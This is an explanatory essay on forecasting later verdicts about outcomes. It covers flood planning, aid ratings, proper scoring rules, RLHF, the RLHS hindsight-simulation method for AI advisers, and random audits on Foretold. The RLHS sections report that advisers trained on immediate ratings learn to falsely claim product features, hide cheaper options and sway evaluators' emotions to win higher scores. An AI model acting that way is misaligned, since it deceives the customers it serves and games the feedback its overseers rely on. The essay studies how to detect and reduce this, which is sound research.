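# Judging outcomes by forecasting what informed people will later conclude about them

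## What it means to forecast a later verdict

A hindsight verdict is people's judgment of an outcome after they have learned its consequences. A verdict forecast is a prediction of what that judgment will be. People choosing between plans can use such forecasts to get some of the benefit of hindsight before they choose. The idea has come up in the evaluation of development aid, in proposals for funding science and in the training of language models.

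In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published a plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary from flooding until 2100. Anyone who read the plan that year could say whether it looked sound. That is an immediate rating, a judgment people make before they know any of the consequences.

About ten years later the Environment Agency carried out a full review. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier moved from 2065 to 2050. In the 2012 plan, the two most favourable options for the end of the century were upgrading the existing barrier at Woolwich and building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer together, and the agency kept them all open. It also cut its projection of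 intertidal habitat lost by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598.

This hindsight verdict is limited, since nobody yet knows whether the estuary will stay dry in 2090. But the reviewers knew things that no reader in 2012 could have known. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes how the review started from ten years of monitoring data, used them to make new estimates of costs and benefits, and then used those estimates to revise the plan. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* lists among the findings that sea level rise was accelerating and that defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change.

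For a verdict forecast, someone could have asked forecasters in 2012 how likely it was that the first full review would still name Woolwich and Long Reach as the two leading options. The question is invented, but we now know that the review did not name those two as the leading options. A forecast of 0.3 would have given the planners about a decade's warning not to rely too heavily on them.

### What the forecast gains and what it assumes

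Forecasting a later verdict is faster than waiting for it, and it also separates prediction from judgement. Someone who rates a plan immediately has to predict what will follow from it and decide how good that would be. If she predicts badly, she will give a bad rating however sound her values are. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI advisers, formalises this problem by defining a person's "foresight value" as the benefit she expects, given what she believes about the world after talking to the adviser. The adviser can influence those beliefs, so it can raise its own rating by making her too optimistic. Judges who see the consequences first are free of what the paper calls "the burden of foresight". In a verdict forecast, that burden falls on a forecaster, whose predictions can later be compared with what happened.

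Thorough evaluation also takes time, and few people can do it well. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) proposed that people, and later AI systems, predict the results of intensive evaluations. Judges would then need to evaluate only a few randomly chosen items, and the predictions would cover the rest. We call this a random audit.

This approach works only if someone eventually reaches a verdict. The estuary plan suits this approach because the agency scheduled its reviews in advance, with monitoring every five years and a full review every ten. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) shows a fifteen-year monitoring review added in August 2026. Development banks also produce verdicts routinely. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *IEG Data* holds ratings of lending projects, most of them on six-point scales. The evaluators later assess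 some projects more fully, and the new ratings replace the earlier ones. A forecaster asked to predict a project's rating would therefore need to know whether the earlier or later rating counts.

A written standard makes a verdict easier to specify. The *Rating System of Ex-post Evaluation* from JICA, Japan's aid agency, gives a project the top mark for effectiveness if it has achieved at least 80 per cent of its plan, and the middle mark if it has achieved between 50 and 80 per cent. Two judges with the same figures should reach the same mark. But a project can earn the top mark by achieving a plan that had the wrong aims.

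*Minding the Gap* (2023), a World Bank working paper, found that donors' own ratings of project success give limited information about what the projects contributed to development outcomes. Yet such ratings can be quite predictable. In an earlier World Bank working paper, Geli, Kraay and Nobakht built statistical models that predicted the Independent Evaluation Group's eventual ratings from characteristics visible early in a project's life. The models did better than World Bank staff's assessments of their own projects during the work. The researchers then applied the models to projects still in progress, forecasting verdicts without an AI adviser or a betting market.

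The two papers do not study exactly the same ratings, so their findings cannot simply be added together. They still show that predictability is not enough, because a forecaster could predict an evaluator's marks almost perfectly and yet tell a government very little about which projects help people.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A forecast of an event is about something that happens in the world, such as whether a storm surge will overtop the river wall at a given place before 2035. A record of water levels settles the question without anyone having to judge whether the plan was good.

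A forecast of a verdict on that event adds a second uncertainty, about the judges. A panel might approve of a plan after a flood because the defences kept the damage small, or condemn it after a dry decade because it cost too much. Suppose a forecaster gives a flood a probability of 0.1, and thinks the panel would approve with probability 0.25 after a flood and 0.75 without one. Her forecast of approval is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.70. Better hydrology would improve the 0.1 but not the other two numbers, which depend on who sits on the panel and what its members care about.

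In what Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, a model generates a plausible outcome and an evaluator sees it before giving a rating. For the estuary, a panel might read a model's account of the winter of 2035, with its surge tides and repair bills, and then rate the plan. The panel would actually be judging made-up consequences, whereas a verdict forecast predicts how people will judge the consequences that really occur. Simulation produces a verdict without any waiting, but that verdict is never checked against the facts unless someone later collects the real verdict and compares the two.

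Finally, people may want to know whether a decision was wise at the time. Luck with the climate can make a careful plan fail or a careless one succeed. If the 2012 planners used the best sea-level projections of their day, the later change of deadline doesn't show that they judged badly, although it does bear on how well their plan suited what happened. Judges who know the outcome find it hard to separate the two questions because of hindsight bias (seeing a result as having been foreseeable) and outcome bias (grading a decision by its result). A forecaster needs to know which question the judges will answer, since forecasts for "was it a wise choice?" and "did it turn out well?" can differ widely for the same plan.

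### Resolution, calibration and scoring

Resolution is the moment when the forecast event or verdict becomes known, so someone can score the forecast. (Statisticians also use the word for a forecaster's ability to tell likely occasions from unlikely ones.) The question about Woolwich and Long Reach would have resolved in April 2023, when the agency published its update. "Was the 2012 plan a success?" would never have resolved, because it doesn't specify a judge, date or standard.

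Once many forecasts have resolved, we can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many verdicts a 0.7 probability of approval, about seven in ten will be approvals. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) makes this comparison for 85 rain forecasts by the US Weather Bureau. It rained in 7 per cent of cases when the forecast probability was below 0.20, in 40 per cent when it was between 0.60 and 0.79, and in only half when it was 0.80 or more. The forecasters could distinguish wetter occasions from drier ones, but they were far too confident.

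Calibration also affects how much work the judge has to do. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, a forum post, considers a group predicting what a trusted judge will say in ten years about the economic benefit of a policy. If the group is calibrated, its forecast already equals the average of the estimates the judge might reach after further research. Suppose the group's forecast is 0.7, and more research would move the estimate to 0.9 with probability 0.6 and to 0.4 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.7, so for the forecasters the research adds only risk. The post therefore suggests that a judge may need no more information than the forecasters had, and could concentrate on checking that they were reasonably calibrated. That seems right if the forecasters keep revising until the judge decides. If they made their forecast ten years earlier, the judge does need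 more information, because the judge's role is to take into account the consequences they couldn't yet see.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A score should therefore reward knowledge as well as calibration, without giving forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Brier complained that older ways of checking weather forecasts encouraged "playing the system", in which the forecaster studied the scoring formula and announced something other than what he believed.

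A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes in a probability distribution F gets the best expected score by reporting F, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives its penalty for a yes-or-no question as (Y − q)², where q is the reported probability and Y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If a forecaster believes that a review panel will approve the flood plan with probability 0.7 and reports 0.7, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the panel approves and 0.7² = 0.49 when it does not, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.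 The table compares these results with those for two other reports, and with those under the penalty |Y − q|, the distance between report and outcome.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty under plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The forecaster minimizes her expected Brier score by reporting her true belief, whatever it is, whereas plain distance would reward her for claiming a certainty she does not have. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term measures how uncertain the question is and does not depend on her report. The second is the penalty added by misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p.

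Published scores are comparable only if they use the same scale and direction. Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every score. In his set of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and he calculated that a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, less than half of 0.42, because the forecasters had some idea which days would be wet. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that Gneiting and Raftery count higher scores as better, while most of the more recent literature counts lower ones as better. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Metaculus, a similar site, uses logarithmic scores, which are also strictly proper and penalize a confident mistake much more heavily.

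A proper score gives a forecaster an incentive to report honestly how likely she thinks the panel is to approve a plan, but not whether she approves of it herself. If she thinks the plan is bad but sees a 0.7 probability that the panel will approve it, she should report 0.7.

### How language models learn from human ratings

Several uses of verdict forecasts involve language models and build on a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. First, developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between its answers and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts evaluators' ratings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the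 usual form, in which the reward model gives each answer y to a request x a number r(x, y), and the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The function σ turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability, with a gap of 0 giving 0.5 and a gap of 1 giving about 0.73. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and that training a model too hard against it can move the model away from what they want. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

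The reward model is already a kind of forecaster, since it predicts what a human judge would say about an answer that no human has read. But it usually predicts an immediate rating. Liang and colleagues observe that RLHF relies mostly on assessments people give right after an interaction, before they have acted on the advice and seen the results. If raters instead know the consequences when they compare answers, the same training procedure produces a reward model that predicts hindsight verdicts.

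## Training AI advisers on ratings given after simulated consequences

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the chat has not yet received the product, so training on her rating rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations. Liang and colleagues argued at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 that delaying the feedback until people know how things turned out would reduce the problem. But this is slow, and it is hard to justify giving people bad advice to record how much they regret following it.

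Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences instead of waiting for them, in a training method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). A language model plays the customer and rates the adviser only after it is shown how its purchase turned out.

### From a conversation to a training signal

The adviser is a small language model whose instructions include product details that the customer can't see. In one of the paper's examples, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution and asks which of three sets have 8K and which of those costs the least. Option A ($1,860) and Option C ($1,438) both have 8K. Option B costs only $1,010, but the adviser's list does not specify its resolution.

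A second, larger language model plays the customer. After the conversation, it can buy A, B, C or nothing. The researchers first have it reason in writing, then record which of the four option letters it gives the highest probability.

The simulated customer then learns whether the product it bought has the feature it needed. The larger model judges the service only after this simulated consequence. For training, the judgment is a comparison in which the simulated customer visits two stores, each with its own chatbot, and picks the one whose service it found more satisfying. Training on immediate ratings follows the same steps but leaves out the consequence.

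The comparisons can train the adviser in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for the usual kind of RLHF, in which a reward model scores the adviser's new answers. The researchers add a penalty if the adviser drifts too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the new answers. It works through the stored pairs and minimises

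−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]),

where y₁ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y₂ is the other one, π is the adviser's probability of writing an answer and π₀ is the starting model's. The loss falls as the adviser becomes more inclined than the starting model to write the preferred answer and less inclined to write the other. The constant β sets how strongly a given change in those probabilities counts.

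### What a purchase is worth

Liang and colleagues measure whether customers end up better off by calculating a utility from the facts of the purchase, regardless of what anyone thought of the service. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying one that has the feature scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. If she does, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

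If an adviser falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution and she buys it, her utility is −1. If the adviser truthfully tells her that none of the sets have 8K and she leaves without buying one, her utility is 0. If she buys a suitable set for $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one costs $800, her utility is 800/1,000 = 0.8.

The measure is crude in some respects. Wasting $400 and wasting $4,000 both score −1, and a customer who buys nothing scores 0 even if the shop had exactly what she wanted. But it distinguishes whether a customer was satisfied from whether she was well served.

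It also makes the problem with immediate ratings easy to calculate. Suppose a customer prefers one store to another with probability σ(d), where d is how much more utility she thinks she got from the first. If she believes the false claim about 8K, she thinks she gained 1 at the dishonest store. She bought nothing at the honest store and gained 0 there, so she prefers the dishonest store with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. Once she knows what she bought, she compares −1 with 0, and the probability drops to about 0.27. Waiting until then to collect her rating changes the false claim from an answer that training usually encourages to one it usually discourages.

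### Foresight value and hindsight value

The general version of this argument rests on three quantities. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which includes her beliefs about the products. Her foresight value is

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], with each future state sₜ drawn from P(· | z).

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the benefit she gets from taking action aₜ in state sₜ, the sum runs over the next N steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later benefits less weight. P is her own prediction of what will happen. The adviser's words can raise her foresight value by changing z, which changes P.

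The hindsight value adds up benefits in the same way, but it uses the states that actually occur and counts only the benefits the customer has already received. Liang and colleagues assume that the adviser's words don't alter how the world works, so a chatbot's praise for a television doesn't increase the screen's resolution.

The AI-expected hindsight value uses states from the AI's own world model, which predicts what the customer will do and what will follow. Developers can calculate this value during training because nobody has to buy anything. The adviser's words still affect all three quantities by influencing which action the customer takes. This is appropriate because advice helps or harms people only through what they do with it.

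### What the reward model predicts

In the PPO version, the evaluator knows the outcome of the purchase, but the reward model does not receive it as an input. Liang and colleagues write the reward model's score as r(x, y) in their appendix on training, where x is the prompt and y is the adviser's response. The reward model therefore has to predict from the text alone which response an evaluator preferred after learning what each one led to.

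The reward model is in effect making a verdict forecast, and its training loss supports this reading. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the response the evaluator preferred. The σ term is the reward model's probability for the preference the evaluator later expressed, and its negative logarithm is the logarithmic score. Because that score is strictly proper, the reward model does best by matching the true probability of each hindsight preference.

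The verdict being forecast is rather artificial, though, because the evaluator is a language model judging a purchase that never took place. Good results for the finished adviser also don't prove that the forecasts are calibrated, since PPO can work well enough with scores that only rank the answers correctly.

The shop also makes forecasting unusually easy. The reward model gets the same prompt as the adviser, and in the paper's examples that prompt includes the product list. If a response claims 8K for a TV listed as 4K, the reward model has enough information to predict that the customer will be unhappy. Predicting how someone will feel in five years about career advice would depend on many facts that no prompt would contain.

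DPO uses β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the reward instead of training a separate forecaster, so any prediction of the evaluator's verdict is implicit in the adviser's own probabilities.

### Can an inaccurate simulation give honest feedback?

In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues write that hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They reason that an evaluator who already has an outcome in front of her doesn't need to make a prediction that the adviser could influence. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but if its errors don't depend on what the adviser said, the adviser gains nothing by making her too optimistic.

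Suppose, as an invented example, that a simulation misreports whether a television has 8K in 20 per cent of cases, regardless of what the adviser said. A customer who buys an unsuitable set will appear to have a utility of −1 in 80 per cent of cases and +1 in the rest, for an average of −0.6. Now suppose instead that the simulation makes no random mistakes, but in 60 per cent of cases copies the adviser's claim into the consequence without checking it. The table compares the average utilities an evaluator would perceive for a customer who doesn't care about price.

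| Advice and action | Before any consequence | True outcome | Simulation with 20% random errors | Simulation that copies 60% of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of 8K, customer buys | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Truthful "none has 8K", customer buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful claim of 8K, customer buys | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the simulation makes random errors at a rate of e, the average differences between ratings shrink to 1 − 2e times their true size. The order of the ratings stays the same while e is below 0.5, but they carry less information as e approaches 0.5, and above 0.5 they favour bad advice. This supports the central claim that an inaccurate simulation can be good enough, provided it is right more often than wrong.

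In the copying simulation, by contrast, the errors depend on what the adviser says. The false claim now gets a higher rating than the truthful "none has 8K", so training again rewards the adviser for lying. This could easily happen in practice, because a language model that reads the whole conversation and then writes what happened next may well continue "this set has 8K" with a customer enjoying an 8K picture. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the adviser's unsupported claims away from the part of the system that decides what the product is really like.

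The danger seems greatest when the adviser and the world model are the same model. If that model mistakes option B for an 8K TV, it can recommend option B and then simulate a satisfied buyer. The feedback would confirm the mistake, even without any attempt to deceive. The shopping experiments did little to test for this, because a separate, larger model played the customer and the facts about each product were listed.

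Errors in the simulation can also distort ratings when they don't depend on what the adviser says about a product. Suppose every television of one brand has 8K in the simulation, but none does in reality. Nothing the adviser says will change that error, but it can influence which television the customer buys, and its ratings will improve if it steers people towards that brand. Customers then end up with the wrong television, even though the adviser hasn't manipulated the evaluator's predictions. For the ratings to be right about which advice is best, the simulation's errors must be unrelated to the customer's choice as well as to the adviser's claims. This is a much stronger condition, and a world model that is more accurate about some products than others will not meet it.

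The evaluator can also be a source of error. In defining hindsight value, Liang and colleagues assume that people can accurately estimate the benefits they have received so far. On their project page, they write that an adviser can raise its reward by manipulating the evaluator's emotions as well as her beliefs. An evaluator who knows the consequence no longer has to predict it, but if she enjoyed the conversation, she may still rate it generously after learning that the television is no good.

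### How far ahead to simulate

What the paper proves mathematically concerns the length of the simulation. A simulation that stops N steps after the conversation misses everything that happens later. Liang and colleagues show that the estimated difference in value between two advisers must then lie within

γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ)

of the true difference, where R is the gap between the largest and smallest possible benefit in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, R is 2. The possible error is 18 when N = 0, 6.3 when N = 10 and only 0.09 when N = 50. Two advisers can't differ by more than 20 in total on this scale, so the guarantee at N = 0, which is how the paper classifies ordinary feedback, is almost worthless.

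A second result extends the bound to evaluators' comparisons. If two conversations differ in value by 1, an evaluator who knew the whole future would prefer the better one with probability σ(1), or 0.73. An evaluator with 50 steps of hindsight would prefer it with probability between 0.71 and 0.75.

These bounds cover only the error from stopping early, and assume that the steps the evaluator sees are the ones that would really occur. Simulating the future adds another error, which grows with the number of steps. If the simulation can misjudge the expected benefit of each step by up to ε, the errors in a comparison between two advisers could add up to 2ε(1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9 as before, this is 0.69 when N = 10 and almost 1.0 when N = 50. Extending the simulation from 10 steps to 50 is still well worth it here, since it nearly eliminates the early-stopping error of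 6.3. But no extension will bring the total error much below 1, and two advisers who differ by less than that could be ranked in the wrong order.

This is a worst case, and errors that affect both advisers equally would cancel. Still, it shows why the proof can't establish that accuracy is unimportant, so that claim depends entirely on the argument about independent errors.

The argument is strongest when something other than a language model determines the consequence. Liang and colleagues suggest programming as an example. A user asks for code that fits a curve to some data, and an evaluator may well prefer the curve that passes through every point, although it will predict new data badly. Running the code on new data produces a result that a persuasive explanation cannot change. For proofs, they suggest generating varied cases, including extreme ones, so that the evaluator can see whether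 an argument works beyond the conditions the user had in mind. Where no such test exists, developers who are able to wait can avoid the simulation's errors by training on real delayed outcomes.

### The experiments with simulated customers

In their published experiments, Liang and colleagues tested advisers for shopping, restaurant recommendations and the choice of online courses. The shopping experiments used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as advisers and Llama-3.1-70B as the customer. For each adviser, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, then tested the results on another 1,200 scenarios.

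The Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) advisers are far weaker than the chatbots people use in 2026. There is no simple way to adjust the results for this progress, because a stronger adviser might mislead customers in subtler ways and a stronger simulator might predict consequences better.

A language model produced the training ratings in both conditions, so what the paper calls RLHF was in practice training on AI feedback. To check that this was a reasonable substitute, the researchers asked 30 people to evaluate each of ten scenarios from the training data. The language model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are very few. A model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts. Agreement with a majority also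 provides little information about customers who disagree with it.

The researchers gave the simulated customer either all the information (oracle hindsight) or only some of it (partial hindsight). Partial hindsight resembles the position of a real buyer, who learns about the television she bought but not about the others in the shop.

Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, with most customers giving it five out of five, but their average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can be worth less than −1, at least 71 per cent of these customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. Partial hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised the average utility to 0.18.

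The improvement is large, but 0.18 is not a high score. An adviser that persuaded everyone to buy nothing would score 0. Perfect advice wouldn't always score 1, because in some scenarios no product is suitable and the best the adviser can do is say so.

Partial hindsight also led to a utility of 0.18 with DPO. With immediate feedback, PPO led to lower utility than DPO and a wider gap between ratings and utility. Liang and colleagues don't settle why. One plausible reason is that under PPO the adviser keeps writing new answers and can search for whatever the reward model scores highly, whereas under DPO it learns only from existing answers.

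Partial and oracle hindsight gave similar results. The researchers conclude that customers' mistaken predictions were the main problem, and that a lack of information about the other products mattered much less. That seems right for outright lies about the product a customer buys, since even partial hindsight exposes those. But partial hindsight does not expose a product that the adviser failed to mention, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The adviser trained with partial hindsight tells the customer that only option A qualifies. The customer buys it, finds that the racks do adjust, and has no reason to complain. By the paper's measure the purchase is worth 770/950, or 0.81, so the harm is small. But the adviser concealed the better offer, and feedback from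 this customer would not discourage it from doing so again.

In the shopping task, the language model made up the customer's side of the conversation, the choice and the rating, but the system gave the simulated customer what the paper calls "ground truth" information about the item it had bought. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ratings improve when evaluators know the consequences, but much weaker evidence that ratings improve when the simulated consequences are partly wrong. The exact wording of the hindsight is hard to assess, because the comparison prompt printed in the appendix has space for the prices, the customer's requirement and the two conversations but none for the outcome.

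Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond the training task. Liang and colleagues tested advisers, each fine-tuned on a single task, on three general benchmarks. One was TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat falsehoods. They report that the damage from immediate feedback persisted there and that the hindsight-trained models consistently did better than the baselines. A model that learned to misdescribe televisions might plausibly become less truthful about other things too. All of these results come from the team that proposed the method.

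### The study with 200 people

The main test with real people compared two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through the online research platform Prolific. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from the test set and assigned ten people to each adviser in each scenario.

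Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price, and received replies the adviser had generated beforehand. After deciding what to buy, if anything, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who regretted their purchase.

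| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two advisers received similar immediate ratings, so a company that surveyed its customers at the end of each chat would not have known that one adviser was leaving them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings are more informative when an adviser tells people the truth. For the hindsight-trained adviser, these ratings correlated with people's utility, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other adviser.

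The published figures also allow an estimate of how many people bought an unsuitable product. The standard deviation of utility was 0.87 for the first adviser and 0.60 for the second. Squaring these and adding the square of each mean gives an average squared utility of about 0.78 and 0.54. The squared utility is at most 1 for a purchase and 0 for a non-purchase, so at least 78 per cent of the first group and 54 per cent of the second must have bought something. Together with the means, this implies that about half of the first group and between 5 and 15 per cent of the second bought an unsuitable product.

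People who bought nothing received no new information before giving their hindsight rating, so it was just a second opinion of the conversation. They could have made up as much as 46 per cent of the hindsight-trained adviser's group. Some of them may have missed a suitable product because the adviser failed to mention it, and they would never have found out. The average of 3.71 therefore mixes ratings from people who knew how their purchase had turned out with ratings from people who knew no more than before. The utility figures don't have this weakness, since they depend on the products and not on what the participants knew.

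The sample of advice was also much smaller than the sample of people. Because the replies were ready-made, everyone who asked the same adviser the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. The researchers report that the rate of false statements fell from 80 per cent to zero, which is a fall from eight of the ten scenarios to none. They also report a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in hindsight ratings, about what a standard test gives if it treats the hundred people per adviser as independent. But ten people reading the same false claim are not ten independent tests of an adviser. The difference is large enough that it would probably remain significant in a more cautious analysis, though with a larger p-value.

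No one in the study lived with a purchase. The participants spent no money of their own, the researchers told them what to want, and the typical participant finished in just under five minutes. The second rating came from real people who knew one real fact about the product, so it is closer to a hindsight verdict than anything in the adviser's training. But it doesn't show what a customer would think of the television, or of the advice, after watching it for a year.

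## Forecasting a researcher's conclusions, with a random few checked

Careful human judges are scarce, so Gooen proposed random audits in 2018 to make the most of them. In his example, Samantha scores research papers from 1 to 10. Other people have a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, giving a probability for each possible score. Samantha then picks ten of the papers at random and reviews only those. After several rounds, readers can see how well the forecasters predict her scores and decide how far to trust the forecasts for the papers she didn't review.

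Gooen calls this prediction-augmented evaluation. Its main attraction is that the judge can take more time on each evaluation. A reviewer who normally spends four hours on a paper could spend forty on each of the few she draws at random. Gooen would prefer organisations to individuals as judges, because an individual who promises an evaluation several years from now may not be around to do it.

Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, had already proposed something similar for online discussions. A trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments, and a machine learning model trained on those judgments predicts what the moderator would think of the rest.

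### Why it pays to be honest about items nobody checks

Suppose the judge checks each item with probability p, and a forecaster who reports q earns a score only on the items the judge checks. If S(q) is her expected score when the judge checks everything, her expected score is now

p × S(q) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × S(q).

Multiplying every option's expected score by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best, so if the scoring rule is proper, the forecaster should still report what she believes.

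Suppose a forecaster thinks a panel has a 0.7 probability of approving a plan, and she earns $10 × (1 − Brier penalty) for each checked forecast. The table shows her expected pay per item.

| Report | Judge checks every item | Judge checks 5% | Judge checks 5%, pay is 20 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $0.375 | $7.50 |
| 0.7 | $7.90 | $0.395 | $7.90 |
| 0.9 | $7.50 | $0.375 | $7.50 |

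Honest forecasts have the highest expected pay in every column. But in the middle column their expected pay is only two cents higher than for exaggerated ones, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend an evening reading about the plan. To restore the original incentive, the organisers have to pay 20 times as much for each item the judge checks. Random checks then save the judge's time, but the organisers' expected bill for forecasts is the same as if the judge had checked everything.

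Forecasters also must not be able to predict or influence which items the judge will check. If they know the selection in advance, they can neglect the other items. A selection that depends on the forecasts is even worse, because forecasters can then gain by misreporting. Gooen considers letting judges pick out the most questionable forecasts, but warns that this could distort incentives. If the judge checks 5 per cent of the items with forecasts below 0.8 and half of those with forecasts of 0.8 or higher, then on the original pay scale our forecaster expects $0.395 if she honestly reports 0.7, and $3.90 if she reports 0.8.

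Finally, a forecaster's pay depends partly on luck. Someone who covers 20 items has a 36 per cent chance that the judge checks none of them, however good her work was. If she dislikes risk, the higher pay for checked items also gives her a reason to move her reports towards 0.5, where she earns the same whatever the judge decides.

### The Foretold experiment

Gooen and several colleagues tried the idea on Foretold, an online forecasting platform, and published the results in December 2019. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books (*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*). She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before the industrial revolution favoured industry more than the continent's did.

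Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate, which the organisers call her prior. This was usually a distribution over how confident she expected to be in the claim, from 0 to 100 per cent, after ten more hours of research. The forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research.

The main group of 19 forecasters, which the organisers call "network-adjacent", came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. The organisers had recruited them through other forecasting platforms and events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

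Once the forecasts were in, Van Nostrand used a random number generator to draw eight of the ten claims and spent six hours researching them, an average of 45 minutes each. She then drew two of the eight and spent another three hours on each. For the other six, she reread her notes a week later and judged the claims again. The organisers found her highly consistent. That is reassuring, but two claims are too few to tell how often a longer investigation would overturn her initial judgment.

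Van Nostrand drew eight claims out of ten, so each forecast had an 80 per cent chance of counting. The experiment hardly tested whether people still make an effort when the judge checks only one item in twenty. The organisers noticed that the forecasters cared most about how interesting a question was, and next about how well it paid. Such people might work hard on an interesting claim even when they are unlikely to be paid for it, but they might also neglect an important claim that is dull.

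The organisers paid each forecaster a base sum, plus an amount that depended on how far she outperformed the group's combined forecast. They doubled the payments after seeing the results, because the original scheme was too harsh. Paying people to beat the group also discourages them from sharing what they know, since improving the others' forecasts lowers their own pay. Several forecasters wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew that Van Nostrand would read them.

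In a comment on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a reader pointed out another difficulty with payment. A proper scoring rule has to penalise bad forecasts, but an open website can't easily take money from its users. Suppose the organisers pay a forecaster in proportion to how far her Brier penalty falls below 0.25, the penalty for always saying 0.5, and pay nothing if it is higher. If she believes 0.7 and reports it, she earns 0.16 with probability 0.7, or 0.112 on average. If she claims to be certain, she earns 0.25 with the same probability, or 0.175 on average, so she earns more by exaggerating. The organisers can solve this by paying a base fee large enough to cover any losses they deduct from it.

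### How well the forecasters did

The organisers averaged the forecasts for each claim and scored the result with a version of the logarithmic rule, on which a perfect score is 0. The average score was about −0.5 for the network-adjacent forecasters and about −4 for Van Nostrand's own priors. A second group, hired through an online crowdworking platform, also scored about −4.

A forecaster scores about −0.5 by giving a 70 per cent probability to something that then happens, and about −4 by giving it about 5 per cent. These figures fit base-2 logarithms, under which a forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question always scores −1. The comparison is loose because these forecasts were distributions, but it suggests that a score of −4 reflects misplaced confidence more than ignorance.

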